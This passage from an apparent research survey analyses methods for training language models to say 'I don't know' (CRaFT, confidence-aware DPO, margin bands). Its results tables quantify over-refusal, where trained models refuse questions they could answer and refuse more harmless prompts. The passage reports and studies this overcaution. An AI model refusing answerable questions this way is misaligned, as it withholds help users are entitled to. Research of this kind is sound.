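Yang and colleagues compared their threshold method, which they call Absolute, with Multisample, which turns each of the ten sampled answers into its own training example. They trained Llama-2-Chat-13B with SFT for both methods, using τ = 0.1 for Absolute. The scores below are for TriviaQA, in percent.

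| Method | Accuracy | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.71 | 0 | 0 | 50.00 |
| Prompt only | 64.70 | 33.77 | 12.50 | 60.64 |
| Absolute | 71.30 | 47.70 | 9.94 | 68.88 |
| Multisample | 68.88 | 67.72 | 15.89 | 75.91 |

Multisample scores 20 points higher than Absolute on prudence and 6 points higher on over-conservativeness. The two scores cover groups of very different size, because the untrained model answered 74 percent of the questions correctly. Per 100 test questions, Multisample refuses about 4.4 more that the untrained model got right and about 5 more that the model would otherwise get wrong, assuming that training corrected few of the original errors. For a user who considers an error as bad as a correct answer is good, the lost correct answers nearly cancel out the avoided errors.

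Accuracy falls by less, 2.4 points, partly because it also counts questions that the model newly gets right.

Multisample probably works like a higher threshold. At temperature 0, a model that had learned the proportions in its training data exactly would tend to refuse when its true accuracy fell below about 0.5, instead of 0.1, because wrong samples would then outnumber right ones. The training sets also differed in their share of refusals. Under Absolute, only about a quarter of the questions were beyond what the model could be expected to answer. Under Multisample, every wrong sample became a refusal, and the model got half the questions wrong at temperature 0, so refusals probably made up close to half of the examples. Multisample also gave the model about five times as much training, with ten times the examples for half as many epochs.

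The difference was larger on a set of unambiguous questions from Google searches, where over-conservativeness was 9.80 percent for Absolute and 24.37 percent for Multisample.

The clearest evidence of spurious refusals comes from 1,000 questions that the model itself wrote and originally answered correctly. The Absolute model refused 8.0 percent of them and the Multisample model 9.4 percent, while an untrained model with the same prompt refused 1.5 percent. At τ = 0.1, the most lenient threshold that ten samples allow, a question that a model answers reliably would almost never get the label "unknown", so most of these refusals must come from training on other questions.

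### Multiple-choice questions

Yang and colleagues' models rarely refused questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test, when trained only on TriviaQA. The largest loss in their results came after the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the original 8,000 training questions. For the Multisample model, prudence on MMLU rose from 9.53 to 78.95 percent and over-conservativeness from 4.15 to 44.61 percent. The honesty score improved from 52.69 to 67.17 percent, but accuracy fell from 49.90 to 33.73 percent.

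Guessing makes the 44.61 percent look worse than it is. With four options, random guessing is right about a quarter of the time. The untrained model scored 47.17 percent. If each of its answers came from either knowledge or a random guess, about 30 percent came from knowledge and another 18 percent were correct guesses. More than a third of its correct answers would have been guesses.

If the trained model refused those lucky guesses at the same 79 percent rate as the questions it had got wrong, they would account for about 29 of the 44.61 points. The remaining 15 points would be refusals of about a quarter of the questions it actually knew. That is still a serious loss, and it came from adding only 3.5 percent more questions.

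Sampled labels also work poorly for multiple choice. A model that guesses at random will get at least one answer right in ten draws 94 percent of the time, so τ = 0.1 would label nearly every guessed question as known. Multisample errs more severely in the opposite direction, turning about three-quarters of the samples on a guessed question into refusals, all in the same multiple-choice format as the questions the model knows.

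### Labels from another model

Cheng and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for other models, which is the closest their work comes to an experiment with label noise. They built one training set from Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers and another from Baichuan2-7B-chat's, then ran SFT on each. If Mistral got a question wrong, they paired it with a refusal even if Llama could answer it.

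Refusals of known questions rose from 19.24 percent of the test set to 27.68 percent with Mistral's labels and 36.37 percent with Baichuan's. The TRUTHFUL rate fell from 74.75 percent to about 69 and 62 percent, respectively.

These increases can't be attributed to wrong labels alone, because the borrowed sets also had more "unknown" labels, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Training on more refusals would make the model more cautious even if every label were right. Their figures allow a rough check on which effect was larger. The model should have become worse at telling known questions from unknown ones if the wrong labels were mainly responsible, but should have refused more of both kinds if the extra refusals were.

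| Source of labels | Share of known questions refused | Share of unknown questions refused | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (its own) | 43% | 84% | 83% |
| Mistral | 61% | 92% | 85% |
| Baichuan | 81% | 97% | 84% |

The second pattern fits the results better. The odds of refusing known and unknown questions alike roughly doubled with Mistral's labels and rose five- to sixfold with Baichuan's. The model was also about as accurate as before on the questions it still answered.

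The conclusion depends somewhat on how we measure the model's ability to tell known from unknown questions. The ratio between the two odds stays close to 7 in all three rows. Another standard measure, *d*′, assumes that the tendency to refuse is normally distributed and takes the distance between its averages for known and unknown questions. It falls from 1.18 to 1.13 with Mistral's labels and to 0.96 with Baichuan's, so Baichuan's labels may have caused some confusion as well.

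Borrowed labels are also milder than random errors. The same questions tend to be hard for different language models, so Mistral's label will often be right for Llama. Scattering the same number of errors at random might do more damage.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) replaced a random 30 percent of the SFT responses with abstentions, regardless of what the model knew, before reinforcement learning. In another run, the researchers chose the abstentions by whether the base model answered correctly. "I don't know" dominated the training data in that run, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to the number of abstentions and suggest limiting them to 20 to 30 percent. The result agrees with the pattern in the label swap, though the later reinforcement learning makes it hard to isolate the effect of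 either kind of label.

### Refusals that come from the prompt

Some refusals that look like a result of training may come from the test prompt. Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score compares a trained model whose prompt invites it to refuse with an untrained model whose prompt doesn't. Adding the invitation without any training produced a score of 36.63 percent in the 7B model, 12.50 percent in the 13B and 4.93 percent in the 70B. It also lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 69.07 to 44.58 percent.

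For the 13B model, the prompt-only score is higher than the Absolute model's 9.94 percent, though both had the same invitation. Training on sampled labels therefore reduced unnecessary refusals on TriviaQA compared with the prompt alone, but it increased them on questions the model wrote itself.

*Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models that answer from supplied legal documents. A model instructed to refuse if the documents were insufficient often refused even when they contained the answer. Without the instruction, it almost always answered, so it could evidently find the information.

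Prompts can't explain all the refusals. Cheng and colleagues trained their SFT model on questions without an invitation to refuse, and LLaVA-1.5 refused often after SFT even when its prompt contained only the image and question. By contrast, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included a refusal instruction in half of the training prompts, and removing it from all the test prompts reduced accuracy on unanswerable questions to zero. How much a learned refusal depends on an instruction therefore varies with the training.

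*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on newer models. Its current version tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic problems with a conclusion to mark true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5 percent of the problems, all of which had a true-or-false answer. On one dataset, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9 to 23.2 percent.

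When Ling and colleagues removed the option again, the models got about 66 percent of the abandoned problems right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer but declined to. That is true of some problems, but random guessing would get 50 percent right. If the models either solved a problem or guessed, they solved only about a third of this group. On average, answering would benefit a user unless they consider an error more than about twice as bad as a correct answer is good.

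Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. They take this as evidence that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever its meaning. But one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that the model was treating the extra option as a substitute for "Unknown". The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps of proof, as we would expect if their abstentions reflected real uncertainty.

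Other results support the idea that something besides uncertainty contributes to abstention. A classifier judged that in 40.6 percent of abstentions, the model's written reasoning had already reached the correct answer. Small instruction-trained Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" more often than their base versions, though this gap mostly closed in the larger models.

These findings may not apply to factual questions. In both logic datasets, "Unknown" can be the correct answer, meaning that the premises don't determine the answer. A model that picks it may be making a logical error rather than declining to answer. On three multiple-choice tests that rely more on knowledge (ARC, MedQA and MMLU), the same models chose "Unknown" for at most 2.5 percent of questions, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Current models therefore seem to lose few answers on such questions when invited to refuse,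 although Llama-2-7b-chat lost more than a third of its correct answers on TriviaQA.

### What a controlled test would need

To measure the harm done by wrong labels, an experimenter would have to change the number of wrong labels without changing the number of refusals. The label swap changed both. A simple design has four training sets of 10,000 questions each:

| Training set | Known questions paired with answers | Unknown questions paired with refusals | Known questions paired with refusals |
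|---|---|---|---|
| 50% refusals, no false unknowns | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 50% refusals, 500 false unknowns | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 55% refusals, no false unknowns | 4,500 | 5,500 | 0 |
| 55% refusals, 500 false unknowns | 4,500 | 5,000 | 500 |

Comparing sets with equal shares of refusals would show the effect of the wrong labels, and sets with equal numbers of false unknowns would show the effect of the extra refusals. The experiment would need reliable true labels. To get them, the experimenter could draw a hundred answers to each question with varied prompts, check the grader by hand, and keep only questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

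Real false unknowns, by contrast, cluster among questions the model answers with middling accuracy and questions whose valid answers the grader tends to reject. Because 500 scattered errors may affect a model less than 500 errors on similar questions, further versions of the experiment should place the wrong labels where sampling and grading errors would put them.

A fair comparison of SFT and DPO should start both from the same warmed-up model and give them a similar amount of further training on the same questions. One version should use clean warm-up labels and another noisy ones, since a refusal learned during the warm-up could otherwise look like an effect of DPO. The DPO runs should also test both kinds of bad pair, those that rank the refusal above a wrong answer and those that rank it above a correct answer.

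Each trained model should then answer new questions that the original model reliably got right, including some on subjects close to those of the false unknowns. The experimenter should test every model, including the original, with and without an invitation to refuse, to separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. Detecting a rise in spurious refusals from 10 to 12 percent would take about 3,800 of these questions per model, using a standard test with 80 percent power. Each set would also need several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by a point or two by chance.

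## Conflicting labels on similar questions and labels that go out of date

In October 2024, Zhu and colleagues proposed two causes of over-refusal that come from how researchers build the training set. In a static conflict, two questions that produce almost the same activations inside the model get opposite labels. In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but the question's target reply is still "I don't know". They studied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and designed CRaFT, a method for selecting training examples, to reduce both conflicts.

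### Similar questions with opposite labels

Their example of a static conflict is a pair of questions about airports. A model correctly says that Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in Chicago, so this question keeps its answer. The model also says that Chicago Rockford International Airport is in Chicago, but it is in Rockford, so the target for this question becomes "I don't know". If the model represents the two questions similarly, learning to refuse the second may also make it refuse the first.

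To measure how common such conflicts are, Zhu and colleagues take the model's last-layer activations for each question as a vector *r*. They compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If *U* is the set of unknown questions and *K* the set of known ones, the conflict rate is

(1/|*U*|) × Σ 1[max cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) > 0.97],

where the sum runs over every question *i* in *U*, the maximum is over every question *j* in *K*, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is therefore the share of unknown questions with at least one known question above the 0.97 cut-off. They report significant rates at this cut-off across several combinations of model and dataset.

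The rate is hard to compare between training sets or models. Adding known questions can only raise the rate, because it uses the closest match. A similarity of 0.97 also means different things in different models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of similarly worded prompts had an average similarity of 0.90 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct but 0.98 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

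On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, questions with similar vectors may not be similar. The last-layer vector at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the letters A to D. Two questions on unrelated subjects can have nearly the same vector because the model gives B the highest probability on both. If B is right for one and D for the other, the first is labelled known and the second unknown. Zhu and colleagues attribute such conflicting labels to sudden jumps in the output probabilities, but the function that produces these probabilities is continuous.

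They select questions by the model's certainty as well as its accuracy. For MMLU, certainty is high when one letter has most of the probability, whether or not that letter is correct. For TriviaQA, certainty is the average similarity in meaning between ten sampled answers. They keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest, which lowers the conflict rate. The drawback is that questions the model gets wrong with confidence tend to drop out of the refusal examples. For example, a model that is sure Rockford's airport is in Chicago gets no training to refuse a question about where the airport is.

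### Labels that training makes wrong

Zhu and colleagues illustrate dynamic conflict with the question of how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The model first answers 1, which is wrong, so the target becomes "I don't know". During training the model's answer changes to 3, which is correct, but the target stays the same.

To see how often this might happen, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly with near certainty, then measured its accuracy on the whole training pool again. They call this preliminary run rehearsal training. The table shows how many of the questions with initial accuracy below 0.5 improved.

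| Dataset | Questions in the preliminary run | Questions below 0.5 | Of these, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 5,175 | 3,318 (64%) |
| MMLU | 500 | 5,175 | 3,252 (63%) |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 5,175 | 3,571 (69%) |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 5,175 | 3,551 (69%) |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 42,457 | 5,102 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 42,457 | 5,034 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 42,457 | 5,061 (12%) |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 42,457 | 9,553 (23%) |

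These figures count any improvement, however small. For MMLU, they measure accuracy as the probability the model gives the correct letter, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts even though the model would still get the question wrong. If all 3,571 improved questions had become answerable, accuracy on the pool would have risen by about 25 points, but ordinary fine-tuning on a random sample of MMLU questions raised accuracy on held-out questions by only 2.7 points, from 66.8 to 69.5 percent.

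Lower confidence could also explain much of the MMLU result. If fine-tuning moved the probabilities of all four letters closer to 25 percent, the correct letter's probability would rise where it had started below 25 percent and fall where it had started above. The counts fit this pattern, since only 9 to 23 percent of the questions where the correct letter started at 50 percent or higher improved.

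On TriviaQA, some of the improvement must be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy on a question stays at 0.3, a second set of ten answers will contain more correct ones than the first about 40 percent of the time. Sampling the untrained model twice would show how much of the 12 percent is due to chance.

"Known" labels can also go out of date. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of correct answers from 66.8 to 55.0 percent, so the model could probably no longer answer some questions labelled known. CRaFT checks for outdated labels only among the questions labelled unknown.

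### How CRaFT selects its examples

The method has five steps:

1. Measure the original model's accuracy and certainty on every question in the pool.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly with near certainty, then measure its accuracy again.
3. Discard the questions that started below the label threshold and improved in the copy.
4. From the questions at or above the threshold, keep those with the highest certainty and their correct answers. From the remaining questions below it, keep those with the lowest certainty and pair them with "I don't know".
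5. Fine-tune the original model on the result, with four refusals for every answer.

The paper describes the third step in two ways. In the text, the step discards a low-accuracy question unless its accuracy fell, but in a figure caption it does so only if the accuracy rose. For TriviaQA, the text's rule would remove every question with no correct answers in ten, because its accuracy can't fall further. Only questions that the model sometimes answers correctly would then be left to receive refusals. The caption's rule is more sensible and probably the intended one.

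The MMLU numbers are also not quite consistent. A training set of 5,000 questions with four refusals for every answer needs 4,000 refusals, but with a threshold of 0.5, only 1,604 low-accuracy questions remain after the third step. The researchers presumably used a higher threshold or a smaller set.

### Fewer errors and fewer correct answers

The table compares CRaFT with training on correctness labels alone for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each of the two rows between these methods shows the result of adding only one of CRaFT's filters. All figures are percentages of test questions except the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), and "refused" is the percentage answered neither correctly nor wrongly.

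| Method | MMLU: correct | MMLU: wrong | MMLU: refused | MMLU: THS | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: refused | TriviaQA: THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 18.8 |
| With certainty filter | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 | 12.8 |
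| With drift filter | 62.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 45.8 | 20.5 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 21.5 |

CRaFT has the highest THS on both datasets, but it didn't reduce over-refusal on MMLU, where the refusal rate was 22.6 points higher than with correctness labels alone. Its THS was higher there because it made fewer errors, and for this model an error counts about twice as much as a correct answer.

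Zhu and colleagues don't report what share of originally correct answers became refusals, but these totals set a minimum. Correct answers fell by 13.5 points from the untrained model, and at most 9.6 points of that loss can have become errors. So on at least 3.9 percent of all questions, and probably many more, CRaFT's model went from answering correctly to refusing.

CRaFT's extra refusals were better targeted than random ones. If the correctness-only model had refused extra questions at random to match CRaFT's refusal rate, it would have scored 47.0 percent correct and 15.9 percent wrong. A fairer comparison would give the correctness-only model a stricter threshold, so that both refuse equally often.

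The same pattern appeared across two models and four datasets, where CRaFT had a higher THS than correctness labels in all eight comparisons but gave fewer correct answers in seven. The preliminary run was tried at four sizes, and the MMLU figure of 34.0 comes from the best one. The other three scored between 27.7 and 31.2.

The certainty filter restored some correct answers on TriviaQA, but errors rose by more. On MMLU it reduced correct answers by 6.4 points. If static conflict were a main cause of over-refusal, the filter should have restored correct answers on both datasets.

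*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, repeated the TriviaQA comparison with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. In this comparison, the training method affected the THS far more than the choice of examples did. With LoRA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 2.0 with CRaFT and −0.5 with correctness labels, compared with 21.5 and 18.8 when all the parameters were trained.

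### Does overlap cause the lost answers?

Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested static conflict more directly by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU with three different selections of known questions. The known questions with the lowest accuracy should resemble the unknown questions most, and those with the highest accuracy least.

| Known questions used in training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
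| Highest accuracy | 50.4 | 6.9 | 42.7 |
| Random | 61.4 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| Lowest accuracy | 64.0 | 25.3 | 10.7 |

The first row has the fewest correct answers, but it should have the most if overlap caused over-refusal. The model may have learned from known questions close to the boundary that it should still answer questions of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that overlap makes it harder for the model to learn to refuse, which is nearly the opposite of the original claim. Separating the groups did make the answers more reliable. The model correctly answered 88 percent of the questions it attempted in the first row and 72 percent in the last.

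They also estimated how each refusal example affects other questions, using the dot product of their gradients. A large positive value means that training on the example makes the model more likely to refuse the other question. The examples that most increased refusal of unknown questions also tended to most increase refusal of known ones, with a correlation of 0.886. They conclude that selecting examples can reduce over-refusal but can't eliminate it.

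In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found many refusals of known questions even when the two groups were fairly easy to separate. They divided Llama-3-8B's wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the model's attention to the subject of the question. If this changed the output greatly, the error came from a learned association, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two often appear together. If the output changed little, the model was guessing with hardly any knowledge of the subject.

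Guesses produced different activations from correct answers, and a simple classifier distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.93. Activations for errors from association were much more similar to those for correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.69. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 guessed questions paired with refusals and 1,000 correctly answered questions paired with their answers. The fine-tuned model refused 82 percent of new guessed questions, but also 29.5 percent of new questions that it had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

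Some of those refusals were to be expected, since an AUROC of 0.93 means the classifier's scores for guessed and correctly answered questions still overlap. If the scores were normally distributed, a classifier that refused 82 percent of the guessed questions would also refuse about 12 percent of the correctly answered ones. The observed rate is more than twice that, so overlap probably explains only some of the refusals.

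The same model refused only 28 percent of the questions that led to errors from association. A filter that keeps only low-certainty questions probably has a similar weakness, because models tend to make these errors with high certainty. Adding such questions to the training data may not help much. When Cheang and colleagues trained on them instead of the guesses, the model refused only 33 percent of new ones.

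### How refusal spreads inside a model

Refusal can also spread between questions that have little in common. In September 2026, Son and colleagues compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of four similarly worded prompts. In one set, the prompt to refuse for lack of knowledge asks for a fictional character's phone number, and the prompt to refuse for safety asks for the number of a resident in the user's building. The two matching prompts that a model should answer ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

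At each layer, Son and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations for refused prompts and those for the matching answerable ones, which gave a direction associated with each kind of refusal. Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, and they separated clearly only in the final layers. They conclude that a model selects refusal before it selects a reason for refusing.

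They tested this by adding each direction to a model's activations as it read answerable prompts. This generally made refusals more common, by a lot in Llama 3 and a little in Gemma 2. Training on a false unknown could therefore strengthen a general tendency to refuse, even if no known question closely resembles it. This is an inference, because the knowledge refusals in the study were correct refusals about invented or unverifiable things.

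Son and colleagues independently tested CRaFT by training some of their models with it. They then trained these models further on safety data that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. The last column shows refusals of harmless prompts from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution.

| Model | Training | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: wrong | TriviaQA: refused | Harmless prompts refused |
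|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
| | CRaFT | 51.6 | 8.7 | 39.7 | 59.6 |
| | CRaFT, then safety | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 35.3 |
| | CRaFT | 43.8 | 11.0 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| | CRaFT, then safety | 44.8 | 11.6 | 43.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 82.8 |
| | CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.2 | 37.5 | 68.6 |
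| | CRaFT, then safety | 67.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 32.4 |

After CRaFT, Llama and Qwen refused many more harmless prompts, although the training was about knowledge. Gemma refused fewer, so the effect isn't universal.

The safety training restored about half of the correct TriviaQA answers that Llama had lost and nearly all of Gemma's, without causing Gemma to make more errors. Since this training wasn't about trivia, the models had probably been refusing questions they could still answer. However, Son and colleagues chose this order of training partly for its results on these same tests. With the order reversed, Gemma answered only 43.6 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

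### The same conflicts in preference pairs

Both conflicts could arise in DPO because researchers usually fix the preference pairs before training. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes this as a limitation of DPO, which learns only from the two replies stored for each question. None of the experiments on these conflicts used DPO, so the argument below is inferred from its loss function.

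The airport questions would produce two opposed pairs. For O'Hare, "Chicago" is chosen and the refusal is rejected, while for Rockford it is the reverse. If the model couldn't tell the questions apart, the two gradients would cancel and DPO would teach it nothing about either. SFT would instead teach it to say "Chicago" half the time and refuse the other half.

The result changes when one label is more common, for the same reason that the balance of pairs matters across a whole training set. Suppose a share *u* of a group of indistinguishable questions are labeled "unknown". At the minimum of the SFT loss, the model refuses every question in the group with probability *u*. If DPO then starts from that model with β = 0.1 and reaches the minimum of its loss, it multiplies the odds of refusing by (*u*/(1 − *u*))^10.

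| Share of the group labelled unknown | Refusals after SFT | Refusals after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% |

DPO therefore pushes each group towards always refusing or never refusing, though less strongly if training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. A training set with equal numbers of known and unknown pairs overall could still cause many spurious refusals on a topic where most pairs are unknown.

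Dynamic conflict may be milder in a pipeline like Cheng and colleagues', where the replies come from the model after its warm-up. If the model has learned during the warm-up to answer the Scottish football question correctly every time, it produces no wrong reply to reject, so no pair can be formed. But if only seven of its ten replies are correct, a wrong one is still available, and the pair ranks the refusal above it. A developer could catch this by recalculating the label from those ten replies, without extra sampling. That check would miss any drift during DPO, so a method would have to update the labels as training proceeds to handle it.

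Some changes to DPO could make false unknowns more harmful. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* adds a penalty on the reference model's most likely reply, which applies while the trained model gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one. When an answerable question is labeled "unknown", the reference model's most likely reply is often the correct answer. The penalty would directly lower the probability of that answer, which ordinary DPO on the same pair may not do.

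The wording of the refusal may matter as well as the label. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), DPO on unsafe requests inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities when the refusals were written by people, which made them improbable under the SFT model. Refusals that the model wrote itself had neither effect. If this also holds for "I don't know", a warm-up that makes that response more probable may prevent some spurious refusals during DPO, even when the labels are wrong.

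## Margin thresholds, filtering and noise-tolerant losses

Developers can drop questions with doubtful knowledge labels from training or reduce their influence. The simplest way to drop them is a margin band, which replaces the single label threshold with two. Questions with a sampled accuracy at or above the upper threshold are labeled known, those at or below the lower threshold are labeled unknown, and those in between are dropped.

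### What a margin band removes

Suppose again that true accuracy is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the researcher draws ten answers per question, and that a question should count as known if *p* is at least 0.5. The next table compares a single threshold of 0.5 with a band that drops questions with three to seven correct answers, and with a stricter band that keeps only questions whose ten answers are all right or all wrong.

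| Rule | "Unknown" labels that are wrong | Answerable questions labelled "unknown" | Questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5 | 8.5% | 8% | 0% |
| Drop 3 to 7 correct | 1.3% | 0.7% | 45% |
| Drop 1 to 9 correct | 0.05% | 0.01% | 82% |

Filtering with the band from 3 to 7 leaves a smaller share of the "unknown" labels wrong than drawing a hundred answers per question with a single threshold, which leaves 3.5 percent wrong. But the filter discards nearly half the questions, and about four-fifths of the discarded refusal examples had the right label.

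Filtering drops fewer questions when few have a middling accuracy. With the distribution of accuracy fitted to Llama 3.2-3B's results on HaluEval, the same band would drop about 24 percent of the questions and reduce the share of wrong "unknown" labels from 2.6 to about 0.3 percent.

A band catches grading errors only when they leave the count of correct answers in the middle. If a grader randomly misses a quarter of the correct answers, a single threshold of 0.5 labels a question with *p* = 0.6 as unknown half the time, while the band does so only 10 percent of the time. But if a string match rejects "Beethoven" every time, the *Fidelio* question is scored as having no correct answers in ten and looks like one of the safest to refuse.

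The band can even increase the share of such errors among the questions labelled unknown. Suppose 1,100 questions are spread evenly over the eleven possible counts, and ten of the 100 questions at zero are there only because of grader errors. Those ten make up 2 percent of the 500 questions labelled unknown under the single threshold, but 3.3 percent of the 300 still labelled unknown after the band is applied.

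The other weakness is that the model gets no training on questions inside the band. A user who thinks a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good would want an answer at *p* = 0.6 and a refusal at *p* = 0.4, but the band removes most questions of both kinds. The model then has to generalise from clearer cases, and it may well lean towards refusing. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU using only the known questions with the highest accuracy, it refused four times as many test questions as when they used those with the lowest accuracy.

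### Preference pairs for the questions in the middle

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set a band with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 for LLaVA-1.5, an open image-reading model, but kept the questions inside it for preference training. They graded sampled answers by string match, then had a language model review the rejected ones. This review can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it removes false unknowns that the band would miss, though it may also accept some wrong answers. They also added questions that the image could not answer and gave these a confidence of 0.

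Their method, confidence-aware DPO, builds its pairs as follows:

- For a known question, a correct answer ranks above a refusal.
- For an unknown question, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer.
- A mixed question, with a sampled accuracy between the thresholds, gets two pairs. One ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, and the other ranks a refusal above a wrong answer.

If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the DPO margins of the two pairs and *q* is the sampled accuracy, the loss on a mixed question is

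loss = −*q* log σ(*M*₁) − (1 − *q*) log σ(*M*₂).

Known and unknown questions have only one pair, so for them this is ordinary DPO.

Mixed pairs include the correct answer, which an ordinary unknown pair omits. In the lookup-table example, the model gives a correct answer with probability 0.60, a wrong one with 0.35 and a refusal with 0.05. If only four of ten samples are correct, a single threshold of 0.5 labels the question unknown. Ordinary DPO then raises the refusal's probability to 0.44 and lowers the correct answer's to 0.53 by the time the refusal's score has risen by a factor of 10. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the question is mixed, with *q* = 0.4, and training raises the scores of both the refusal and the correct answer. When the refusal's score has also risen by a factor of 10 under this rule, the correct answer has a probability of about 0.85 and the refusal about 0.15.

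Wang and colleagues tested the 7B model on four sets of questions unlike those used in training. The next table gives the averages in percent. "Band with SFT" is the model they fine-tuned without the mixed questions. The last column is their trustworthiness score, the scoring rule with *c* = 1.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.9 | 41.1 | 0 | 17.9 |
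| Band with SFT | 41.9 | 15.9 | 42.2 | 26.0 |
| Confidence-aware DPO | 52.7 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 31.7 |

Dropping the doubtful questions did not stop the fine-tuned model from losing more than a quarter of its correct answers. On A-OKVQA, one of the four sets, it scored 47.2, below the untrained model's 57.1. Confidence-aware DPO lost far fewer correct answers on average, but on MMMU, a knowledge-heavy test, they fell from 34.7 to 19.7 percent. Wrong answers fell much further, from 65.3 to 23.7 percent, so most users would accept the loss of correct answers.

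DPO also kept more correct answers than SFT in experiments without a band, so the table doesn't show how much of DPO's advantage comes from the mixed questions. A better comparison comes from runs in which Wang and colleagues used DPO throughout and changed only the pairs for mixed questions. The results are again averages over the four sets, in percent.

| Pairs for mixed questions | 7B: correct | 7B: refused | 7B: score | 13B: correct | 13B: refused | 13B: score |
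|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over wrong | 50.3 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 52.7 | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| Correct over wrong | 55.1 | 18.6 | 28.8 | 56.4 | 16.5 | 29.2 |
| Both, unweighted | 52.9 | 20.4 | 26.1 | 55.2 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| Both, weighted by *q* | 52.7 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 55.5 | 21.5 | 32.5 |

Using correct answers instead of refusals as the preferred replies kept the rate of correct answers about four to five points higher, as expected from the lookup table. Weighting by confidence had a smaller effect. It beat the best alternative by one to two points here, and by 0.2 points for the 7B model on 1,000 questions like those in training, a difference that could easily be chance. All four runs include the mixed questions, so they don't show the effect of leaving those questions out of DPO, or whether 0.8 and 0.2 are good thresholds.

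### Filtering by distance from a probe's boundary

A count of correct answers is only one way to find doubtful labels. An and colleagues use the model's activations instead. Zhu and colleagues' CRaFT filter judges certainty from the model's outputs, but this method, called GeoDe, judges it from how far a question lies from the dividing line of a probe:

1. Ask the model 10,000 TriviaQA questions and sort them by whether it answers correctly.
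2. Train a linear probe to predict this from the model's last-layer activations. One version reads them at the end of the question, and the other near the end of the model's answer.
3. Apply the probe to the other 77,600 or so training questions and measure how far each lies from the dividing line.
4. Keep the quarter of these questions that lie farthest away, and discard the rest.
5. Pair each remaining question on the "known" side with its correct answer and each one on the "unknown" side with "I don't know", then fine-tune the model with SFT.

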